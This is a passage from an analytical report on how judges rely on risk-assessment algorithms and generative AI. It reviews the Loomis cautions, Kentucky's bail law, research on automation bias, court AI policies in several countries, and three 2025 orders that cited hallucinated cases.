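- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
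- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The Department of Corrections uses it for decisions after sentencing, which is what its developers designed it for.

Loomis's own case gives little reason to expect cautions to work. The report on him already included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing a sentence, and the judge cited them when ruling out probation. The judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without them. That may be true, but a judge who had been anchored by the scores would probably believe it too.

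The duty to give other reasons is also easy to meet. COMPAS draws on the criminal file, so a defendant with a high score will often have a record that the judge can cite as a separate reason. A defendant who thinks the judge relied on an improper factor has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is very difficult once the judge has mentioned the record.

### How far to discount a score

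*State v. Loomis* (2017), the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, makes the main criticism of the cautions, which is that they encourage judges to be sceptical without telling them how far to discount the score. The caution about minority offenders, for instance, mentions "questions" but neither names the studies nor gives their results. An analysis by the news organization ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labeled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, though the company behind COMPAS disputed this. A judge who reads only the caution can't tell whether to adjust a black defendant's score slightly or ignore it.

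How much judges should discount a tool's estimate depends on how its accuracy compares with their own. Suppose that a judge and a tool each estimate a defendant's risk, that neither is systematically too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If *J* is the judge's average squared error and *T* is the tool's, the most accurate weighted average of the two estimates gives the tool a weight of *J*/(*J* + *T*). The tool gets half the weight if *T* equals *J*, a fifth if *T* is four times as large as *J*, and four-fifths if *T* is a quarter as large. Judges who are warned only that the tool makes mistakes learn that *T* is above zero, which is compatible with any weight below 100%. They would also need to know *J*, and they rarely get feedback on their own predictions.

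The opinion comes closer to usable advice where Bradley quotes the Department of Corrections, which expects its staff to disagree with a score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances that the tool misses. As an example of a misleading score, the department describes a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offense on their record. The 10% figure gives judges a rough idea of how often to depart from the score, and the example shows what kind of case to look for. The court did not include either the figure or the example in the required cautions.

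Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted sentencing judges to state on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. That would force judges to engage with the score. But Abrahamson acknowledged that the Supreme Court had struggled to understand COMPAS, even after written briefs and long oral arguments. A trial judge with a full docket would probably find it even harder to understand.

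Nobody seems to have tested whether the Wisconsin cautions changed any sentences. The closest evidence comes from a flight simulation that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Half of the 80 students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. Six times, the aid's recommendations contradicted the instruments. These students followed the bad advice 3.9 times on average. Almost a quarter followed it all six times, and only one never did.

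These students noticed the warning and, if anything, took it too seriously. They guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still did what it recommended. The warning was also more useful than Wisconsin's, because it identified a more reliable source to check.

All the students who had the aid heard the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have made more mistakes without it. They were also busy steering, while a judge at sentencing has more time to think. A warning can help when it comes at the right moment, as in the *AI Watchdog* experiment with a manipulative chatbot. But Wisconsin's cautions appear in every report with a COMPAS score, so judges may soon stop reading them.

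### Kentucky's recommendation

Kentucky changed the bail recommendations attached to defendants' risk scores. When police booked someone into jail, a court officer interviewed the person and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge set bail after a few minutes. The officer could mention the person's risk level, which was based on a checklist score of 0 to 5 points for low, 6 to 13 for moderate and 14 to 24 for high.

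A law that took effect in June 2011 left the checklist unchanged but required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who still wanted money bail had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough.

To follow this recommendation, judges would have had to set bail without money far more often. Albright calculates that 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, while judges had previously set such bail in only 32%. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend such bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

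Judges could already learn the risk level before the law, so the law lets researchers separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the law, using high-risk cases, which got no recommendation, as the comparison group. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases.

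Some of that rise may have come from judges having to consider a risk level they had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20% or so, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A 2024 draft by Albright put the effect in these cases at 50%, and some later work cites that figure.

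Another check supports the same conclusion. Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Judges could already see that these people were low risk without the score, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, a study of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases, found that Kentucky's law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases before trial. Both changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. The more lenient decisions also led to more missed court dates and pretrial crime.

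Even at first, judges departed from the recommendation very often. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. If that figure also applies to Albright's cases, the share with lenient bail rose from 32% to about 45%. Since 90% of cases came with a recommendation of lenient bail, judges must have overridden it in at least half of them, so having to give a reason by phone, such as "flight risk", evidently did little to deter them.

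### Who gets the blame

Albright thinks that the recommendation changed decisions by reducing the consequences of mistakes for the judge. In a simplified model, a judge who doesn't require money bail faces blame *B* if the defendant then misses court or is rearrested, which happens with probability *p*. A judge who does require it faces a penalty *D* if the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, which happens with probability *q*. The judge doesn't require money bail when *pB* < *qD*, or equivalently when *p* < *qD*/*B*.

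Suppose that *q* is 50% and that *B* is five times *D*. The judge will be lenient with anyone whose risk is below 10%. If the legislature recommends leniency, the judge can point to the law when something goes wrong, so *B* might fall to four times *D*. The threshold would then rise to 12.5%, and the judge would be lenient with more people even though their assessment of each person's risk hadn't changed.

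The Kentucky results fit this account, but Albright did not measure blame. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or because agreeing meant they did not have to explain their decisions.

Following an algorithm's recommendation may do little to protect judges from public blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver who then killed a pedestrian. Respondents blamed the judge about 9% more when an algorithm had recommended probation than when the judge had decided alone, and about 6% more when the judge had rejected an algorithm's advice to imprison the driver. The two increases did not reliably differ, and neither appeared in a later sample. Advice from an algorithm did not affect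 whether people would vote for the judge.

This weakens Albright's explanation less than it might seem to, because judges act on the blame they expect, which may be more than survey respondents would give. An election opponent can also make an override look reckless. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over a low bail for someone who later killed, partly because the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment.

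### Which decisions need an explanation

Kentucky's rule required judges to explain their decision only when they departed from the recommendation. Agreeing was therefore easier, because it was quicker and left no reasoning for anyone to criticize. In Kentucky this favored release, as the legislature intended. If a court applied the same rule to a recommendation to jail someone, or to a machine's draft ruling, a tired judge would be more likely to jail the defendant or sign the draft.

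There is a good argument for the rule, though. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides were no better than random, so discouraging overrides could improve decisions. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) provides more evidence. When the tool in that study recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges with high agreement rates released over three times as many defendants as judges with low rates, yet recidivism was the same for both groups. The judges who agreed more often don't seem to have made worse decisions. But this depends on the tool, since closer agreement in Dane County would probably have done harm.

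A duty to explain overrides would be more useful if it screened out bad overrides. Accepting "flight risk" as a reason doesn't do that, because the tool has already predicted the risk of a missed court date and the judge is only disagreeing with the prediction. Anwar and colleagues found that judges often depart from recommendations because they penalize criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool does. These judges are giving more weight to facts the tool already considers. A form could ask them to name a relevant fact that the score leaves out, such as a new job or a threat to a witness. Judges with such a fact could answer in a sentence, and the others would at least notice that they had none.

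A court could instead require reasons in every case, or have someone review a random sample of the cases in which the judge agreed with the tool. The invented example from the start shows how differently these rules treat agreement. In 100 cases, the judge's own view differed from the tool's in 26. This is the work that each rule would create:

| Rule | Judge always follows the tool | Judge ignores the tool |
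|---|---|---|
| Explain overrides | 0 explanations | 26 explanations |
| Explain every decision | 100 explanations | 100 explanations |
| Review a fifth of agreements | 20 reviews by someone else | 15 reviews by someone else |

Only the first rule gives judges less work when they follow the tool. Requiring reasons in every case removes that incentive but takes much more time, and in a bail call of a few minutes judges would probably fall back on stock phrases. Wisconsin's duty resembles this rule, since it applies even when the sentence agrees with the score. However, judges can write their reasons after seeing the score, so the duty would work better if they had to decide before seeing it.

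Reviewing cases where the judge agreed with the tool takes little of the judge's time and is a direct check for over-reliance. If the judge always followed the tool, a random sample of 20 cases would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the tool's ten errors. The reviewer would still have to recognize the error, which is possible in debt cases, as Worledge and colleagues showed when they checked granted judgments against the files. With risk scores, a reviewer can only look for relevant facts that the judge overlooked, and should probably do so before seeing the score.

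No study seems to have compared these three rules, in court or in a laboratory.

### Does accountability make people check?

All of these rules assume that people are more careful when they have to answer for their decisions. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) gives some support to this. Students did simulated flight tasks with an imperfect automated aid, and those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

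*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result for 52 students identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Their automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but there was no such difference among those who were held accountable. This suggests that accountability helps most when the advice is poor.

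But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested experienced professional pilots in a flight simulator, making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Whichever group they were in, pilots who felt accountable for their performance and how they used the automation checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This may simply mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments.

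Judges are probably more like the pilots than the students because they already have to answer for their decisions, so one more form may add little. Requiring judges to give reasons also can't ensure that they feel responsible.

Accountability also works differently for bail decisions than in the student experiments, which had right answers, so the researchers could count every mistake. With bail, only mistaken releases come to light, so holding judges accountable for their results would push them towards detention whatever the tool recommended. Reviewing whether they looked at the relevant evidence instead would avoid this.

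An elected judge might worry about how an opponent would use the findings of such a review, but a judge with life tenure could ignore them. With tenured judges, the review would have to rely on professional pride. The pilots' results give some reason to hope that pride is enough, but no study has tested this on judges.

### Oversight as a substitute for a sound tool

Ben Green objects to all such rules on more basic grounds. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are bad at what the policies ask of them, which is to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The policies then do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty or controversial tool, and the agency and the vendor can blame the human overseer for mistakes that person was unlikely to catch.

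Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes the danger as "procedural theater", in which a person is present but does too little to be a real safeguard.

*Loomis* illustrates Green's point. The court knew that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. It could have told judges to stop using the scores at sentencing until someone had, but it required a warning that no such validation had been done and left each judge to account for that. The Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* recommends the stricter course of excluding tools with secret methods or limiting their use until there is more research.

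Defenders of human oversight can reply that judges do not defer to risk tools as much as Green's argument seems to require. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and Kentucky's judges went back to their old habits despite a law. But this reply only addresses the claim that people defer too much. Green's argument also works if people override the tools often and badly, as Angelova and colleagues found that most of the judges they studied did.

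Judges' oversight of automated tools has purposes besides catching errors. A defendant's rights to a hearing and to reasons would matter even if the judge never improved on the tool's predictions. Removing the tool would not eliminate error, since judges also make mistakes without it.

Green would keep the judge, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the tool. This process would be slow and would require evidence that hardly exists for any kind of oversight, so it might block good tools along with bad ones. But it rightly puts the burden on the state, which can pay for a validation study. A judge with a presentence report and a list of cautions has no way of doing one. A rule that lets judges use a chatbot as long as they verify its output has the same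 problem if nobody has measured how often the chatbot is wrong or how often judges notice.

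## Court policies on generative AI and whether they are followed

Most court policies on generative AI let judges use it as long as they check its output. Many also bar its use for certain tasks, limit which tools judges may use, or require courts to disclose AI use to the parties. These rules protect the parties only if judges follow them or someone notices when they don't.

### Who has written rules

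The judiciary in England and Wales first published guidance on AI in December 2023. The current version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), advises individual judges and their staff. In October 2026 the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, added the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), which covers how the courts adopt and oversee AI tools.

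In 2025, Pakistan's Supreme Court called for guidelines on AI while deciding a rent dispute between two brothers. According to the High Court of Sindh's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2025), the judges welcomed AI for legal research and drafting but warned that automation bias could lead to unjust outcomes. A national judicial committee responded with the *National Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Institutions of Pakistan* (2026).

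The most detailed text is the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), but it is only a draft. The public comment period closed in July, and the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) still called the rules a draft in late November.

Policies in the United States vary by court system. The office that administers the federal courts issued interim guidance in July 2025 but declined to share the text with Bloomberg Government. It told a senator that judges are accountable for all work they perform with AI. In California, Rule 10.430 of the Rules of Court required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by December 15, 2025. Each policy must require users to take reasonable steps to verify the output. But the rule covers judges only in tasks outside their adjudicative role. For deciding cases, California has only a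 non-binding standard.

UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, published guidelines on using AI for courts worldwide in December 2025. Their 15 principles include auditability and human oversight, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* adds that the guidelines call for a clear allocation of responsibility and cover AI systems from procurement onwards. UNESCO can't enforce the guidelines, so each court system has to turn the principles into its own rules.

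The national texts from England and Wales, Pakistan and India differ most on disclosure and record-keeping:

| Type of rule | England and Wales | Pakistan | India (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred tasks | Deciding outcomes or displacing the judge's reasoning | Replacing the judge's final decision | Deciding cases on AI output alone; all risk scoring |
| Tools | Approved tools only | Preference for explainable tools built in Pakistan | Approved tools only |
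| Checking output | Always | At "human validation checkpoints" | Required, but an officer can waive it in writing |
| Disclosure by judges | Not generally required | Must be able to identify AI-generated passages | Parties must be told |
| Oversight | A steering group vets tools | A standard reporting system | Public register, incident database, yearly audits |
| Training | Offered | Must be provided | Compulsory for anyone who has to use AI |
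| Person responsible | The judge | The judge | The judge, plus an officer for each tool |

### Barred tasks

Banning AI from certain tasks is meant to stop judges from handing over their decisions to it. The English position statement bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026).

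It is hard to tell when AI has displaced a judge's reasoning. A judge who reads an AI-written draft, finds it persuasive and signs it may sincerely believe that the reasoning is their own. India's draft policy is even easier to satisfy, because its ban covers only outcomes reached "solely" on the basis of AI-generated information. A judge who skimmed an AI-written draft for a minute could argue that they had met this standard, although the policy also requires "independent judicial evaluation".

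The Gujarat High Court in India adopted a stricter policy in April 2026. Judges may not use AI "directly or indirectly" for any aspect of a decision, including interpreting facts, applying the law and weighing arguments. The policy still allows AI for some tasks, including finding precedents, helping to interpret statutes, outlining a judgment, and "any preparatory intellectual work supporting adjudication" (Prasad, 2026, *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*).

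The lists of permitted and prohibited uses seem to overlap. A judge who asks a chatbot what a statute means is doing permitted research, but is also indirectly using AI to apply the law. The policy treats any violation as misconduct, which can lead to disciplinary proceedings. A judge who isn't sure whether a question is allowed could avoid AI altogether or use it without telling anyone.

India's draft is much clearer about risk scores, which it bans for every purpose, including bail and predictions of reoffending. No authority may relax the ban. Tools like the PSA and COMPAS would be illegal in Indian courts. The ban would remove the danger of judges over-relying on a score, along with any benefit they might get from a sound one.

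It also bars courts from using an "unexplainable" system in any process that could materially affect someone's rights. To count as explainable, a system must be able to give an understandable account of the reasoning and factors behind its output. Language models can produce such accounts, but as Ibrahim and colleagues noted, these may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The ban may therefore go further than its drafters intended. Read strictly, it could cover most chatbots, even though another regulation permits AI for legal research and summaries.

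Breaches of these bans would be hard to notice because outsiders see a judge's rulings but not the prompts. Mehmood and colleagues could tell how often judges in Pakistan delegated substantive work only because JudgeGPT kept logs. Under India's draft, someone harmed by a prohibited use can complain to the court where it happened, but they would first have to find out about it, and the complaint might come before the same judge.

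### Approved tools

Rules about AI tools are mainly meant to stop judges and staff from pasting confidential material into public chatbots. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that approved tools in England and Wales must store data in the UK, have enterprise data protection and work with web access disabled. A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge must assess legal, ethical, operational and security issues before a new product or use can go ahead.

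These requirements do more to protect confidential information than to keep judges from relying on wrong answers. A tool without web access can't look up recent judgments unless it comes with its own legal database, so judges should be especially wary of citations from a tool that has neither. But the English courts also ran pilots on tasks such as summarizing documents and building chronologies, which tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they required.

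India's draft requires an assessment of each tool's risks, including hallucination, before approval. The authorities can also order a trial in a closed environment to measure accuracy and reliability. Neither step requires testing whether judges notice the tool's mistakes, although that determines how many reach the parties. Ben Green would require this kind of evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. India's draft instead sets a presumption in favor of responsible AI adoption and requires written reasons for refusing a tool.

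A court's IT department can block unapproved tools on court laptops, but not on a judge's own phone. Many judges in the JudgeGPT trial's control group said they regularly used AI tools other than JudgeGPT.

### Checking the output

The rule that most directly addresses over-reliance is the duty to verify. Under the English guidance, judges must check any information from an AI tool before using or relying on it, and must "always read the underlying documents".

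The duty to read gives more protection than the duty to check, because a judge who has read the file might notice what a summary leaves out. The guidance lists summarizing large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, but the duty to read removes much of the reason for doing it, since the judge must read the full text anyway. A summary could still help the judge find their way around the file or refresh their memory before a hearing, but a judge short of time will be tempted to read it instead of the file.

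The guidance also advises against using AI for legal research to find new information that the judge can't verify independently. A judge who doesn't already know a precedent cited by a chatbot may not realize that it is invented. The advice is sensible, but judges most need research help when they don't already know the law.

India's draft requires "reasonable care" to verify AI output, but the responsible officer can skip verification by recording reasons in writing. This exception would at least leave a record of which outputs nobody checked, but the draft doesn't limit it to minor tasks, and "lack of time" might pass as a reason. A separate exemption for administrative tools with proven reliability makes more sense, since checking every automatically generated summons would take a lot of time for little benefit.

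A failure to verify comes to light only when someone notices an error. Suppose a judge signs 100 AI-assisted orders without checking any of them, the tool has put serious errors in five, and the parties notice the errors in two. A court that relied on complaints would learn of only two of the 100 breaches and might conclude that judges were following the rule well.

Appeal courts can correct the errors that surface, but the English and Pakistani guidelines contain no penalties for a judge who didn't check AI output. Such a judge might still face the ordinary disciplinary process.

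### Telling the parties

Disclosure rules target reliance on AI that people outside the judge's chambers would not otherwise know about. Parties who know that AI summarized their evidence can check the summary for omissions, and they have the motive and knowledge to do it well.

English judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and under the guidance the same rule covers their use of AI. Witnesses may soon have to disclose more than judges. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

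Courts should arguably treat judges' use of AI differently from its use in witness statements. A witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, and AI can alter it in ways that nobody can detect. A judge publishes reasons, which the parties can examine and appeal however they were produced. But this argument is weaker if AI also wrote the reasons, because a fluent justification can hide that the judge never worked through the case.

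Pakistan's guidelines require more: users must be able to identify which passages AI generated and explain how they verified them, and the judge must record independent reasoning at checkpoints. These two duties fit judicial cognitive autonomy well because they concern both the decision and its justification. But the guidelines are only two pages long and don't specify when the checkpoints come, who reads the explanations, or what happens if a judge has no explanation. The duty to identify passages is also hard to apply when a judge has used AI to polish every paragraph of their own text.

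Under India's draft, courts must inform the parties when AI materially assists in work that may affect their proceedings. Another clause requires courts to declare on a standard form any use of AI that they initiate. If courts attach this form to every order because they used AI to schedule the hearing, the parties will probably stop reading it, just as judges may stop reading Wisconsin's cautions.

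California, at the opposite extreme, requires courts to disclose AI use only when the final version of a work provided to the public consists entirely of AI output, so changing a few sentences may be enough to avoid disclosure. A more useful rule would require disclosure when AI has selected facts, found the law or drafted reasons, but not when it has corrected grammar.

### Records and audits

Only India's draft would create detailed public records. Each court would keep a register of its approved tools, their purposes, their audits and any incidents, and would publish it subject to security and confidentiality. Auditors would examine every tool at least once a year, and high courts would publish annual reports.

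Officers would have to immediately report any error that could have legal consequences, and each court's AI office would share the lessons with other courts. This could reveal patterns that no single judge would see, such as a tool that regularly omits rulings from one court. The weakness is that officers would have to report failures of the tools they supervise, including failures they should have prevented. Some aviation authorities address a similar problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes, but India's draft has no such protection.

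The audits would mainly examine tools, not how judges use them. Auditors would learn more about over-reliance by comparing the tool's output with the judge's final order, but the draft might prevent this. It prohibits using AI in ways that compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations and restricts using AI to monitor judges continuously. These rules protect judicial independence, and courts could probably follow them by letting auditors see totals, such as how often judges changed the tool's output before signing it, without showing them any individual judge's prompts.

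It is also doubtful whether the courts could do the audits properly. Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* cites a February 2026 report that found Indian courts had mostly adopted AI without a plan, at the urging of enthusiastic individuals, and had kept poor records of it. The draft requires courts to conduct the audits in-house, so they couldn't simply send a tool's code and data to an outside specialist.

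### Compulsory training

Training rules are the easiest to enforce, because a court can check who attended. They also address the gap between AI use and training. In UNESCO's survey of more than 500 judicial operators, 44% used AI tools but only 9% had received training, according to OlarteMoure and ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*.

But attendance doesn't show that judges have learned to catch errors. India's draft lists the topics that training must cover, including what AI systems can and can't do, how to identify hallucinations, and how to report incidents. It doesn't list over-reliance, or practice with a tool that fails without warning. Courts would have to review the training's effectiveness at least every two years, but the draft doesn't define effectiveness.

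In Pakistan, judges and staff "must" receive appropriate training, but the commission that would organize it "may" do so and is not required to. The country could build on its course for JudgeGPT, which has already been tested.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the main example of a statute that names automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limitations, override their output, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

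The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. That covers most legal research assistants built for judges. It doesn't cover purely administrative tools, and exceptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks may apply to some summarizers. Because the category depends on the provider's intent, a general chatbot that a judge uses on their own initiative may also fall outside it.

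These duties don't apply yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones it to December 2027. The more general AI literacy duty in Article 4 took effect in February 2025. In the same package, the Commission proposed replacing that duty with one on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy.

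"Remain aware" is a low standard, because warnings alone have achieved little in experiments. A provider might try to meet it with a sentence in the manual. The duty to let users interpret and override the output could do more, especially if regulators take it to mean that users must be able to check a tool's sources quickly.

National authorities would enforce these duties, but the Act forbids them to interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. They could therefore penalize a company for a badly designed research tool but couldn't question a judge about accepting its answer.

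### A named person responsible

All of these policies leave the judge responsible for the final decision. This targets the feeling Peluso Lopes described, that a judge shares responsibility with the machine or has transferred it entirely. Under India's draft, officers can't escape accountability by blaming a hallucination or an opaque system.

The draft would also have a designated officer supervise each tool, verify its output and take responsibility for its use. This could help with problems that individual judges can't fix, such as an outdated database. But it could also create confusion about who checks the output. A judge may feel less need to check a summary that an officer has verified, while the officer may assume that the judge will read the file anyway.

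Naming a responsible person helps most when that person has the time and information to find mistakes. Otherwise the rule mainly determines who is blamed for them. Green raises this objection to human oversight in general.

### Three orders that went wrong

Three American cases from 2025 provide a small test of these rules. Two involved federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, who explained their errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. The third is *Shahid v. Esaam*, from the Georgia Court of Appeals.

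| | Neals | Wingate | Georgia trial court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of order | Opinion in a securities lawsuit | Order blocking a state law on diversity programs | Refusal to reopen a divorce case |
| Source of the text | An intern's research with ChatGPT | A clerk's draft, written with the help of Perplexity | A draft by the husband's lawyer, apparently written with AI |
| Errors | False quotations and misstated outcomes | Wrong parties and misquoted law | Two fictitious cases |
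| Missing check | Draft went out before the usual review | Draft went out before the usual review | Nobody looked up the cases |
| Who noticed | Lawyers in the case | The state's lawyers | The wife, on appeal |
| What changed | A written ban on AI in research and drafting | A second clerk reviews drafts, with copies of cited cases attached | The appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500 |

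Neals's chambers already banned generative AI when the intern used ChatGPT. Neals wrote in his letter that he had communicated the ban verbally and that the intern's law school also prohibited such use. A written ban is harder to misunderstand, but a future intern could still break it secretly. The review that the draft skipped would have been a better safeguard, because it could have caught the errors even if nobody knew AI was involved.

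Wingate's new procedure is more promising because a clerk who has to attach a copy of each cited case will discover if one doesn't exist. The second clerk, who reviews the draft, can compare its quotations with the originals. These checks work equally well for mistakes that people make without AI. They would not have caught every error in Wingate's order, though, because some concerned the parties and the evidence. To find those, the second clerk would also have to check the draft against the case file.

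The Georgia case is the hardest to address with policies on judges' use of AI, because the judge doesn't seem to have used any. American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, which the judge then signs. A rule requiring judges to verify AI output would not have helped unless the judge suspected that the lawyer had used AI. The English guidance addresses this risk by listing signs that a submission may come from a chatbot, including unfamiliar cases, American spelling, and text that seems persuasive but contains obvious errors on closer reading. But requiring judges to look up every case they cite would be simpler and more reliable than asking them to guess whether a lawyer used AI.

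In each case, someone on the losing or opposing side found errors that anyone could confirm by checking a source. Such errors are the easiest to detect. An order that overlooked a witness because an AI summary left her out would be much less likely to make the news, so the publicized failures are a poor guide to which errors are most common.

A white paper that India's Supreme Court released in November 2025 cites a drafting incident in a Karnataka trial court as evidence that hallucination is already a real risk in India, according to LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*.

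### Rules for a judge's own chambers

Many American judges write their own rules, and some ban AI outright, as the Northwestern survey found.

Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas who uses AI to prepare timelines, encourages his staff to use it under three rules. They must clear every new tool with him, run AI-generated work through the editing features in Microsoft Word, and check all AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis, the main commercial legal databases. The database check would have exposed the fictitious cases in Georgia. Word's editing features can improve the prose but don't check whether a case supports the argument.

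Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses AI for work ranging from routine tasks to first drafts of orders. Her chambers guidelines focus on protecting private information. She told Bloomberg Government that many students now arrive having learned to write with generative AI and may assume they can use it in chambers. If she is right, interns whose judge has no policy are in practice deciding for themselves whether to use it.

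Goddard thinks that judges should "run towards technology, not away from it", and she trains other judges to use it. The law professor David Kemp similarly argues that courts should teach interns when to use AI instead of banning it. Staff who are allowed to use AI have less reason to hide what they have done, so the judge knows which drafts need extra checking. However, a ban prevents staff who obey it from becoming dependent on a tool. Neals's experience with one intern shows that some staff won't obey a ban, but not whether breaches are common.

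Chambers rules are easier to enforce on staff than national ones, because a judge works with only a few people and can ask them how they wrote a draft. But no one in chambers is well placed to enforce the rules against the judge.

### The argument over new rules

Attempts to write binding federal rules on AI in the United States have stalled. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports objections that the rules would burden litigators, that rulemaking is slow compared with AI, and that AI is hard to define. Officials are close to shelving the project. The rules would affect litigants more directly than judges, but the same objections apply to rules about judges.

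India's draft shows how hard it is to define which tools a rule covers. It excludes general-purpose software unless AI is embedded in it or augments it, but many word processors and search engines now have AI features, so a judge who accepted a suggested edit in Word might have to declare it. The English guidance avoids this problem by noting that predictive text and search engines already use AI and focusing on the risks of chatbots. That approach works for advice but would be too vague for a rule with penalties.

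Rapid changes in AI are also a problem for rules based on what current tools can't do. According to the 2025 English guidance, public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Models have improved a great deal since then, and a judge who finds a chatbot's analysis convincing might conclude that the rest of the advice is out of date. The position statement has a more durable basis because it reserves reasoning for the judge, however good the tool is. Guidance is easier to revise than a binding rule, and the English judiciary updated its guidance twice in 2025.

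Supporters of common rules point to uneven practice. Kerala's High Court adopted a policy early and required its district courts to use an AI tool to transcribe witness testimony, while Gujarat's was much more cautious. LiveLaw presents this contrast as a gap that national rules should close. *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2026) reports that judges in Pakistan used ChatGPT in an injunction case and a juvenile bail matter in 2023, long before the country had guidelines. Defendants should have the same protection against unchecked chatbot answers whichever judge hears their case.

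National rules may not produce uniform practice. India has 25 high courts, each with its own administrative powers, and Singla (2026), in *Governing AI In Indian Courts*, expects friction between them and the Supreme Court. Pakistan's guidelines let each high court tailor how it implements them (The News, *Here are key guidelines for AI use in Pakistan courts*, 2026). An association of advocates who practice before India's Supreme Court raised concerns about the Court's draft AI regulations and urged more caution in deploying AI (LiveLaw, *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns*, 2026).

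The critics are probably right that courts shouldn't require a form for every use of AI. But their objections are much weaker against a rule that judges and staff must open every source they cite and check every quotation. Such a rule doesn't have to define AI or be revised when the models change, and it requires only work that careful chambers already do. It can't prevent omissions, so courts would still need a way to ensure that judges engage with the evidence.

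### Do judges follow the policies?

No court seems to have published an audit of whether its judges follow its generative AI policy. The English position statement draws on pilots that examined how much checking AI output needs, but a pilot in controlled settings can't show how much checking judges ordinarily do. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's assessment of AI in the courts, a justice minister pointed in a written answer to the judiciary's own policies and published guidance (Levitt, 2025, *Courts: Artificial Intelligence*).

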